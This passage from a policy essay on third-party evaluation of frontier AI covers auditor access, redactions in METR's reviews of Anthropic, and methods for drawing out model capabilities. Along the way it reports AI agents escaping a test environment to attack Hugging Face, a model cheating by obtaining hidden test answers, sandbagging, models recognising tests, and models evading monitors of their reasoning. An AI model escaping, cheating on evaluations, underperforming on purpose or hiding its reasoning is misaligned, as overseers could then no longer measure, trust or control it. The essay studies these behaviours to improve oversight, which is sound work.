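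In the second audit, the developer cheated by answering queries with the model's response to a different input, chosen to reverse the answer while looking equally confident. The researchers used 1,500 classifiers and scored the probe by the chance that it would rate a random manipulated response as more suspicious than a random honest one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection. With final answers only, the probe stayed at about 0.5 regardless of its size or the number of queries. Adding the model's raw score raised the result by 0.08 on average. Adding the hidden layer nearest the output raised it by another 0.06, the middle layer by almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input by 0.05. More queries helped, up to about 100 per model, but only when the probe had access to more than the final answer.

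The third audit tested how well probes could detect lies by four openly available language models with 24 billion to 72 billion parameters. In each conversation, a user asked whether a statement was true, and in some the model had been instructed to deceive. Access to one hidden layer improved the score by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. Training on more conversations could replace some of this access. A probe trained on 3,000 conversations without any hidden layers scored 0.90, while one trained on 100 conversations with one hidden layer scored 0.92. A probe with both 3,000 conversations and one hidden layer scored 0.98. Mistral's model was an exception, because the extra conversations did make up for the missing layers. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035 when it was trained on 3,000 conversations.

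The probes scored much worse on kinds of lie they had not been trained on. Those with the most data and full access averaged 0.99 on the kind they had been trained on and 0.67 on other kinds. When the lie consisted of giving a different answer under pressure than in neutral conditions, the probes for two of the models did no better than guessing. Extra training conversations often lowered scores on the other kinds of lie, plausibly because the probe was learning the peculiarities of one kind.

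An agency should be careful about applying these findings to dangerous capabilities. A fairness gap is an average of what a model ordinarily does, while a capability is the most it can do when used skillfully, and nobody in the study tried to get a model to do something it had not done before. "Compute" in these experiments also means the size of the auditor's probe. AISI improved its hacking results by raising the token budget so that the tested model ran for longer, which is a different use of compute and has a different effect.

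The second audit has the clearest counterpart in real evaluations, although its classifiers took only five numbers as input. An evaluator who works through the developer's connection may be unable to tell from the answers whether they came from the model it asked for. The lie detectors are relevant to *sandbagging*, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. But the researchers could label a wrong answer as a lie because they already knew that the model otherwise answered correctly. An evaluator looking for a hidden ability doesn't know that and would have to trust a detector trained on other lies, which is the situation where the average score was 0.67.

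Goyal, Cen and Ho seem right to conclude that the access auditors need depends on the question they are trying to answer, and that rules should therefore specify access, queries and computing together for each kind of audit.

### What the European Commission can demand

Article 2 of the European Commission's regulation on evaluations requires the access the Commission requests to be appropriate to the evaluation's objectives. Within that limit, the Commission's power is very broad and extends beyond employee-level access. It may demand a connection to the model, access from inside the company, the source code, the weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model. It may also inspect and modify the system's state while using it. These powers plainly cover white-box testing.

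The developer must also make sure that no technical constraint materially impedes the evaluation. For example, a filter that blocked hacking questions would impede a hacking test.

The Commission may require the developer to disable any logging that could track the Commission's access, as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require. A developer that could read the evaluator's prompts would learn what the test was. It could then train its next model to do well on that test, or prepare explanations for poor results in advance. But logs also let a company notice that someone has stolen an evaluator's password, and they can be used to settle later disputes about what the model did. An evaluator that has the developer's logs switched off should therefore keep a complete record of its own.

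Article 2 covers only technical access. It doesn't mention interviews with employees, although an engineer can often quickly explain why a result looks odd. The structured dialogue might help, but the best examples of candid conversations with staff come from voluntary arrangements in the United States.

### Outsiders inside the companies in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR published an outside investigation in August, and Goyal, Cen and Ho describe its terms. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices with seven questions agreed in advance, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information. METR could still report that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, which nobody could have established from outside the company. But the researchers could not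 query the main model involved, so they could not rerun the episode with some detail changed to see whether the agents would do it again.

In early 2026, METR ran a pilot assessment with several AI developers. According to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, any company could withdraw partway through for any reason, and each could redact or anonymise non-public information about itself. METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication to notify them, but didn't ask for their approval. It mentioned redactions only where it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it says that a number of interesting supporting details were removed without a note.

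METR has also reviewed reports that Anthropic wrote about its own models. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied drafts with and without redactions, so the reviewers could see what the public version left out. In May of the following year, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automating AI research. A staff survey that Anthropic relied on provided little evidence, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions.

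That February report contained no specific redactions for METR to comment on. It relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and the staff survey, but only summarised them. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says that METR had seen some of this evidence through other work and did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave it out. So a company can withhold a great deal of evidence without redacting anything, and a rule that covered only redactions would not apply to what it left out.

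METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October to study how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. The work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people and included about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The evaluators saw data on training, computing power and staff numbers, as well as test results for models that Anthropic had not released.

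METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. On Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, the rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The technical report for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 had put the figure at 1.7. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's figure was higher because it included new models that were still internal to the company. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three such models, whose training runs finished between July and October. An analyst with access only to public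 models could not have included them.

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. It let METR publish its highest-level conclusions freely but removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose the redactions and say whether its findings depended on the missing material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The commentator thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, regrets that the analysis of possible bottlenecks was redacted. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but Infobae reports that it also said it had changed its mind about such obstacles several times and was not confident in the conclusion. Outsiders can't examine the reasons for the finding or for METR's doubts about it, although the question is very important.

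METR also read two versions of a risk report that Anthropic issued in August. The public version said that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, where the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that an overall factor above two seemed plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It judged that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*).

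The public sentence may well have been Anthropic's honest best guess. But if an agency had set a capability threshold at a doubling of research speed, officials who read the public report would have thought the company was safely below it, while the private report would have led them to follow up.

### Evaluators with desks

An *embedded evaluator* works inside the developer with access close to an employee's. Anthropic's Dario Amodei promised on 12 September 2026 to bring in such evaluators. Six days later the company announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. The evaluators are to watch models being trained, follow decisions about them and talk directly to staff. Anthropic said details were "still being worked out", according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership*.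 The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would give outside evaluators similar access.

The arrangement with METR is more definite. On 15 October Anthropic said that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. Customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of the models remain off limits. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR may challenge these in public without revealing what they conceal. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access that the company is developing:

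- Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report.
- Those in the second tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge publicly.
- The third tier, so far METR's, adds access like an employee's, with similar publication rights to the second.

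Unfortunately, biology is in the first tier. Wrong answers there could be among the most dangerous, and an outsider who needs the developer's approval to publish can't give the public much assurance. A detailed report on how a model helps with pathogens could itself be hazardous, but this justifies controlling only particular details, which the second tier's redactions would also allow. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and broader publication rights after the review.

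The ban on architectural details has a different purpose. Anthropic fears that its designs could reach the other developers METR works with. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that the company generally tries to share such details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. Within METR, even colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the six evaluators' material.

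Anthropic compares the METR team to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but concedes that the parallel is imperfect. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, thinks the comparison counts against Anthropic, because big banks get teams of examiners with rotating staff and decades of established practice. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects them to spend most of their capacity keeping up with internal documents. His warning about coverage is fair, but small teams can still find problems. METR says that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and discovered several new vulnerabilities. Bank examiners also have the state's authority, while the METR team has only a promise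 from the company, though a fairly detailed one.

### The argument over secrecy

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the November redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints in full. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check. But he argued that explaining exactly what drives the speedup would reveal commercially sensitive information and show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR is worried about.

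People who fear rapid AI progress should take the case for secrecy seriously, because they would not want a method for doubling the speed of AI research to be published. Charnock and colleagues give two other reasonable arguments for secrecy. Details of safeguards can help attackers get past them, and evaluators who work for several developers may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

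Critics reply that the information companies keep secret is often also the evidence. A person familiar with the companies' past dealings told Reuters that disputes over redactions arise because information the companies consider crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks. Reuters also reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. According to CNA, Anthropic later became more open in its negotiations. METR acknowledges that its November report is not transparent about the evidence, and that the public must trust METR's judgement more than is ideal.

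McCandlish's argument is much stronger for methods than for measurements. A description of how Anthropic trains its models could help a competitor train better ones. It is harder to see how a competitor could use the company's private estimate of the speedup, which was just under two. The estimate might encourage rivals by showing that a large speedup is possible, but Anthropic later let METR publish an estimate of about two. The better rule would be for developers to redact training methods but leave in the results, the uncertainty and how the evaluator reached them. Sometimes the training methods will themselves be the evidence, and the public will have to do without it.

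### What an agency could read that the public cannot

Nearly all of these arguments concern publication, and they are far weaker against showing the evidence to a regulator, whose officials don't train competing models. Officials can still leak information, get hacked, or leave for a job at a rival, so an agency that wants the full evidence must first have good security. But a company that calls its secrets too dangerous to publish can't reasonably use the same argument to withhold them from the body whose job is to protect the public.

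The European Commission can see the evidence without redactions, because its experts work on its behalf. It must assess an expert's information security before the appointment, and the expert must keep what they learn confidential. The public has no right to a developer's business secrets from the proceedings. If the Commission moves to impose a fine, the developer receives the documents mentioned in the Commission's findings, with other people's secrets removed. The Commission's rules also allow named outside lawyers and technical experts working for the developer to read almost the whole file unredacted. The Commission can withhold documents from them in exceptional cases, and it does not disclose its internal papers.

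This arrangement is sensible for capability evidence. The public may never see how an evaluator got a model to design a cyberattack, but a competent opponent motivated to find mistakes will have examined most of the details. As far as outsiders can tell, no such opponent has examined METR's redacted evidence from November.

American agencies are worse placed to get evaluators' full findings. The Illinois law leaves the company's redactions in place even for officials, and the FRONTIER Act, which would provide for direct reports to the Under Secretary, is still a proposal. The embedded evaluators work under agreements with the company, and permission to publish a redacted report doesn't give a regulator the redacted material. To get it, an agency would need its own legal power to demand it, ideally one that overrides the evaluator's promise of secrecy.

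Where an agency does have that power, it should ask for a full version of each report for officials and a separate version for the public. The public version should mark every gap, give the reason for it and state whether any conclusion depends on the missing material. METR's November table is a good model for this.

### Grading an audit and writing it up

Readers of an audit also need to know how thorough the auditor was. For this purpose, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, which describe how much confidence the audit's conclusion deserves. The similar access levels of Charnock and colleagues describe what the evaluator received.

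AAL-1 is an audit of particular systems over a limited period. It roughly matches the best current practice, and the auditor still takes a good deal on trust. AAL-2 and AAL-3 require progressively more access and time, and rely less on the company's word. AAL-4 is continuous verification that should hold up even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor. Rival governments might want this kind of assurance before relying on a treaty. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for frontier developers generally and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones.

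METR's embedded team has more access than AAL-1 would require, but far less than AAL-4 would. Anthropic decides which systems are off limits, and a company that wanted to deceive auditors could put damaging material there. There is no particular reason to suspect Anthropic of this, but the higher levels are meant to ensure that nobody has to judge the company's character.

Two reporting formats are meant to keep evaluation reports from omitting basic facts. Leon Staufer and colleagues proposed *audit cards* in 2025 as a standard summary to accompany an evaluation. The cards record, among other things, the level and type of access the auditor had. STREAM, a standard from the same year, covers tests of models' chemical and biological abilities. Authors who follow it explain how the test relates to a real threat, how the testers scored it and drew out the model's abilities, what the model and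 any human comparison group achieved, and how the results led to the conclusion.

Neither format makes a poor test good, and a developer could fill in every line of STREAM for an evaluation that lasted three days. The formats are useful to an agency mostly because they make evaluations easier to compare. If two evaluators report that a model can't help with a biological weapon, but one had a helpful-only version for a month and the other had the public version for a week, the cards should make that difference obvious on the first page. An agency could start requiring both formats immediately, and unlike access to the weights, they would place almost no burden on the developer.

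## How evaluators draw out what a model can do

Even an evaluator with full access and a good reporting format can get a poor performance out of a capable model. In 2024, GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, exploited only 5% of one common kind of software flaw in a set of hacking tests called CyberSecEval 2. A project called Naptime then gave the same model a better harness, and it exploited 71% of the flaws at the first attempt and all of them when it could try several times. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) uses this episode to argue that test results show only the minimum a model can do, which is how AISI regards its own results.

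The *elicitation gap* is the difference between the performance a test got from a model and what a more skilled or better-funded effort would get. Evaluators try to narrow it in roughly nine steps.

| Step | Main cost | Error it helps to remove |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a threat | Specialists' time, sometimes secret intelligence | Testing an ability that no attacker needs |
| Build a proxy task | Up to months of engineering | Taking skill at puzzles for skill at the real job |
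| Fix a human baseline | Many hours of paid expert work | Misjudging how hard the task is |
| Run the plain model | Little | Confusing the model's contribution with the harness's |
| Add tools and a harness | Engineers' time, again for each new model | Taking missing tools for missing ability |
| Raise the computing budget | Sometimes thousands of dollars a run | Taking an exhausted budget for inability |
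| Train the model further | Deep access, good examples and computing | Missing an ability that no prompt brings out |
| Inspect the runs | Slow reading by people who know the subject | Counting accidents as failures, or cheating as success |
| Decide when to stop | A later answer | Stopping at whatever result is convenient |

### Choosing a threat and a proxy for it

Suppose an agency wants to know whether a new model would let a small criminal gang shut down a hospital's computers. The evaluator begins by writing down how the gang would attempt the attack, including what its members already know and where they would get stuck without help. According to UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, testers can't turn their results into an assessment of risk without this work. The description also affects the prompts. An expert's careful instructions wouldn't show what beginners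 could do, so UK AISI suggests taking prompts from recorded conversations between beginners and AI systems.

An evaluator testing whether a model could help a gang hack a hospital can't carry out the attack, so they need a proxy task. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives the condition that a good proxy must meet: a model that fails the proxy must also be unable to do the dangerous task. Suppose the proxy requires the model to discover an unknown flaw in a piece of software. If the gang could get into the hospital's network with a stolen password, a model that failed this proxy might still give the gang all the help it needed. The paper recommends that developers publish their assumptions about what failing a proxy rules out, and justify them to outside experts. Evaluators could usefully do the same, since listing the assumptions takes perhaps a day and shows the regulator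 which failures are good evidence that a model can't do the dangerous task.

A single proxy is rarely enough. UK AISI found that a model's performance can vary greatly between areas of hacking, so a low score in one is weak evidence about the others. The hospital case might need separate tasks for breaking in, moving between machines and disabling the backups.

### Comparing the model with people

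A score of 40% means little unless you know how hard the tasks are. Evaluators therefore have people attempt the same tasks, and must decide how skilled those people should be, how much time they get and whether they may use the internet.

METR's *time horizon* turns these human baselines into a score for the model. METR times skilled people on each task, runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve to the model's chance of success:

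p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for a task, and β sets how steeply the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon *h* is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

METR's time horizon estimates depend on how long people take to do the tasks. Its analysis takes the average time of the people who succeeded and treats it as exact. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis with the uncertainty included. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a reported horizon of 10 hours might really be 4 or 23. Counting the people who tried and failed raises the horizons by 28% to 47%, because successful attempts alone make the tasks look easier than they are. But the time horizons take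 to double changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The trend is therefore much more certain than the estimate for any particular model, which is a problem for a regulator whose capability threshold is a fixed level.

Baselines also get more expensive as models improve. The LessWrong essay *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people complete each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours of specialist work and easily cost over a million dollars, not counting the cost of writing the tasks.

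### Tools, harnesses and a game with two scores

The evaluator next runs the plain model, with only the basic means of attempting the task. This costs little, and if the model succeeds, much of the remaining work is unnecessary. If it fails, the result serves as a baseline for judging what each later improvement adds. The run can also expose a broken test before anyone spends much money on it.

The tools and harness a model is given can also change its score dramatically, even for the newest models. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of game-like environments in which a player has to work out the rules by acting, and people can solve all of them. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model scored 62.7% on the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9% on its Provider Adapter harness. The Provider Adapter harness uses features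 OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in view during a long task.

The right score depends on the question. The foundation treats 62.7% as the like-for-like figure, which is sensible for ranking Astra against a competitor's model. A regulator asking what Astra can do should use 99.9%, because an attacker who can get both the model and the software around it doesn't care which one produced a success.

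A harness, the software environment a model runs in, may suit one model but lower another's score. ShellBench tested models on everyday office and household tasks in five environments. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts* relays TechCrunch's report of the results. Meta's Muse Wonder Full scored 56% in an environment called Pi and 38.1% in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. GPT-6 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 in Pi but lost to it in Claude Code. The choice of model generally mattered more than the environment, but the environment mattered more for the stronger models.

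An evaluator who uses the same harness for every model compares them on equal terms but may measure their capabilities poorly. It is better to try several harnesses, including the developer's own. Developers can help with almost no effort, as OpenAI did when it gave METR a guide to setting up its Codex harness for tests of GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Spending more, and training the model

In AISI's tests of network attacks, scores were still climbing at 100 million tokens, but a larger budget doesn't always help as much. METR gave six models up to $10,000 a run to improve the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements of about 1% and 1.5%. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 also seemed to make progress, but careful checking showed that their gains were random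 noise. More attempts produce more lucky results, so evaluators have to repeat the promising ones before accepting them.

The budget for an evaluation should reflect what serious users spend. A budget of $10,000 a run is less than some OpenAI researchers use in a day. *Research acceleration*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, puts its researchers' daily usage at $2,400 for the median and $23,000 at the 90th percentile, at list prices. A hostile government could presumably afford to spend as much. A gang extorting a hospital probably could not, unless it expected a large ransom.

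Further training can bring out an ability that prompting does not. The evaluator trains the model on worked examples of the task, or rewards it for success, and then tests it again. This requires deeper access than a customer has, and examples that may be scarce or dangerous to collect. The training can also teach the model a new ability instead of bringing out one it already had. An attacker could often train a model the same way if its weights can be downloaded, but if users can reach the model only through the developer's website, evaluators use such training mainly to check whether earlier tests missed something.

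This tuning risks false positives. An evaluator who adjusts the harness for weeks on the same ten tasks may end up with one that works only on those ten. UK AISI therefore uses separate tasks for elicitation and the final test.

### Reading what the model actually did

A model can fail a test for reasons unrelated to its ability, such as refusing the request, losing its connection or putting the right answer in the wrong format. Evaluators have to read the records of failed runs to find these errors, fix them and run the test again. The work is tedious and requires real knowledge of the subject, so a hurried evaluator will be tempted to skip it.

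Evaluators need to read successful runs too. METR's *Notes*, a collection of its shorter research updates, include a study of SWE-bench Verified, a popular test in which models repair real software. METR found that the people who maintain that software would have rejected roughly half of the repairs that passed the automatic tests.

Cheating is the most serious problem. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same simple harness. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test or breaks the task's rules to score better. In some runs, the model obtained hidden tests or answers. METR thinks the wording of the evaluator's instructions can affect how often models cheat.

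Evaluators must use judgement to score runs in which a model cheats. For example, a model might attempt one task 20 times, with 8 honest successes, 6 failures and 6 cases of cheating. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if the evaluator leaves those runs out, and 70% if cheating counts as success. The time horizon is the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time, so the scoring choice determines whether this task is within the model's horizon. METR gave three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol, each based on a different way of scoring cheating, and cautioned that the measurement depends heavily on that choice.

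An agency should want all three. The strict score is best for judging whether the model can do the task as set. But a model that breaks into its own test has shown some hacking skill, and an agency worried about cyberattacks on hospitals should record that as well as the failure on the programming exercise.

### When models outgrow the tests

On 20 November 2026, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones to its measurements. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to a report in The Information, cited by Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task that the best models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

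Part of the difficulty is finding tasks that the models fail. METR needs failures as well as successes to fit its curve and locate the horizon, *h*. If a model completes nearly everything in the suite, a horizon of 10 hours and one of 50 may fit the results about equally well. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, for which METR's interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. Adding harder tasks helps only until the next models complete those too, and each round requires longer and more expensive human baselines.

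The other difficulty is scoring work that requires judgement. A computer can check whether a program runs, but it can't easily check whether a research idea was worth pursuing. METR had models design new AI evaluations and asked its own researchers to score them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying MIT Technology Review, reports that the researchers found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results are informative, but the first depends on the opinions of METR's staff, and other experts might have scored the evaluations higher. An agency that sets a threshold for automated AI research will have to rely more on this kind of evidence. Hacking is easier to score, because an attacker can usually tell whether the attack worked.

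### When to stop

A single verified success shows that a model can do a task. It is harder to decide when to stop testing a model that keeps failing, and the number of attempts matters more than people tend to expect. A model that succeeds in 26% of its runs has about a one-in-twenty chance of failing ten times in a row (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05), yet that success rate would be enough for a criminal gang that could try every night for a month.

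UK AISI has described a three-tier system for deciding how thoroughly to test a model. Automated tests come first and take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a report. If they turn up something worrying, testers spend another week or two on tailored elicitation and some work by human experts. A large jump in ability or a further worrying result leads to several weeks of intensive testing, which can include experiments on how much the model helps people. This saves scarce experts for the models that seem to need them, but if the automated tests miss an ability, no one tests for it more thoroughly. UK AISI acknowledges the problem and treats it as an open question. Testing a few randomly chosen models at all three tiers, whatever their early scores, would partly solve it.

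An evaluator should write down its stopping rule before it sees any results, or it may stop when the answer suits whoever is paying. A reasonable rule for a failing model would require all of the following:

- The last large increase in budget brought no clear improvement.
- A reader who checked a sample of failed runs found no avoidable errors.
- At least two quite different harnesses failed.
- The campaign spent at least as much as the attacker in the threat description could.

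METR's "expenditure horizon" suggests how much an evaluator might need to spend on testing a model. It is the budget at which a person and an AI agent would achieve the same improvement for the same money. Above it, the person is cheaper, so a rational attacker would hire someone instead of buying more tokens. On the NanoGPT contest, METR estimated that people spend about $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed, a figure it calls very uncertain, and the six models' horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. I would have evaluators spend more than the horizon, because criminals can't always find a skilled accomplice, and an accomplice might report them, which a model wouldn't do.

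### Estimating the remaining gap

No campaign closes the elicitation gap completely, but an evaluator can estimate how much is left. The simplest way is to plot the score against the effort. Suppose a model completes 20% of the tasks with $100 a run, 35% with $1,000 and 50% with $10,000. Each tenfold increase in spending has added 15 percentage points, so an attacker with $100,000 a run might reach about 65%. If the curve had been flat since $1,000, more money would probably change little. The curve can't predict the effect of a better technique, though. A plot of GPT-4 Turbo's results with the original harness would not have predicted its higher scores with the Naptime harness.

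Independent teams are better at catching missed ideas. If two teams work on the same model without talking to each other, the overlap between their results says something about what both have missed. Biologists use the same reasoning to estimate how many fish are in a lake. If one team gets the model to complete *a* tasks, the other gets it to complete *b*, and *m* tasks appear on both lists, the estimated number that the model can complete is:

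N ≈ a × b / m

Suppose each of the two teams gets the model to do 20 tasks. If 16 of those tasks are the same, the estimated total the model can do is 25, and the teams have found 24 of them. If only 10 are the same, the estimate rises to 40, and they have found 30. The formula assumes that the teams' successes are independent, which they seldom are. Teams with the same training and favourite tools will find too many of the same tasks, and some tasks are easy for every team, so the estimate is more likely to be too low than too high. Hiring two teams also roughly doubles the cost.

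What users achieve after release is a third source of information, and it can show that a test overstated or understated a model's abilities. OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the software that serves models to users. By contrast, METR's tests suggest that Astra can complete much longer tasks, which would take a person a working week. Naam concludes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks badly overstate what AI can do in real work.

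His argument is good for everyday usefulness, where tasks are messy and nobody has arranged them to be easy to score, but weaker for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's figures cover ordinary use by busy people, who won't spend a month tuning a harness for one job, as a determined attacker might. The most useful record for estimating the elicitation gap is therefore a list of the best things anyone has done with a model in the six months after release, set beside what the evaluator said it could do. The list will be incomplete, because criminals who succeed don't usually publish what they did, but an evaluator whose estimates are regularly too low can use it to raise the next one.

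An agency can test evaluators on models whose abilities have been hidden on purpose. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to show certain abilities only when a prompt contained a password. Further training on a few good demonstrations was often enough to recover the abilities without the password. An agency could give evaluators a mixture of such models and ordinary ones without saying which were which. A team that missed two of ten hidden abilities would have a false negative rate of 20% on that exercise. Its rate on real models could well differ, since an ability nobody has noticed may be harder or easier to bring out than one hidden on purpose.

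### Sandbagging and evaluation awareness

All of these methods work best when the model performs as well as it can. Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, would make a dangerous model look weak, whether the model does it on its own or its developer arranges it. A larger budget doesn't help much against sandbagging, and two independent teams might both reach the same wrong answer.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues studied whether testers could detect sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. One team prepared five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions. Another team, which didn't know which ones, examined the models' answers and internal activity and tried training them further. It could not reliably tell which models were sandbagging. Training brought out the full ability of the sandbagging models,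 even with a single correct demonstration, but it sometimes improved the other models too, so improvement after training was weak evidence of sandbagging.

A regulator mostly needs to know what a model can do, and training answered that question even when nobody could tell whether the model had been holding back. Proof of deception matters more if the regulator wants to penalize someone. The method depends on having a correct demonstration, and Barnett and Thiergart point out that evaluators can't supply one for an ability beyond what people know how to do, such as finding a wholly new kind of security flaw.

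Detectors that read a model's internal activity cannot yet replace tests that draw out what the model can do. The best lie detectors that Goyal, Cen and Ho tested would, on average, rate an honest answer as more suspicious than a lie of an unfamiliar kind about a third of the time.

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. It differs from sandbagging, since a model that recognises a test may try harder. But a model needs some ability to recognise tests in order to underperform selectively, and signs of this ability are increasing. In November 2026, Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor reported in METR's *Notes* that recent models were increasingly able to tell 19 tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend) from 36 tests of capability, often because the setting looked fake. OpenAI found more signs of evaluation awareness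 in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, according to its safety report, which thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

The same report shows GPT-6.2 Astra scoring slightly lower on some biological tests, and thezvi worries that it was sandbagging on them. A small drop is weak evidence of this, because scores also fall by chance or when developers train a model for other things. The model also broke AISI's hardest hacking test in all twelve attempts, so it doesn't appear to have been hiding its skill at hacking. It may still have been sandbagging in biology, and the obvious way to check is to train it further on the biological tasks.

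Evaluators can also read the model's reasoning for signs that it is holding back, if the developer lets them see it. This is worth doing but may become less reliable. METR's researchers briefly trained four models to follow instructions about what to write in their reasoning. On tasks unlike those in the training, the models' average success rate at following such instructions rose from 2.9% to 8.8%. That is still low, but OpenAI also found that in some tests GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitors of its reasoning. An evaluator who finds nothing suspicious in the reasoning should still train the model on the task before reporting that it lacks the ability.

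## How pay and selection affect what evaluators find

An evaluator may know how to draw out a model's abilities but have little reason to try. When the developer chooses and pays the evaluator, a mild report makes the next contract more likely. When someone else pays a flat fee, the evaluator earns as much for two days of testing as for two months, so it profits more by testing less. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a member of California's state assembly, says evaluators tell her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in."

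Low effort is especially hard to notice when an evaluator finds no dangerous capability. An evaluator who reports a capability has to demonstrate it, and anyone with the same access can repeat the demonstration. An evaluator who reports none can show only failed runs, which careless testing also produces. A careless report takes less work and is often still correct, because the model often lacks the capability. If the report is wrong, the mistake comes to light only if someone else later elicits the capability and reports it.

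### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence that a regulator can change this comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that four economists ran with the state's pollution regulator.

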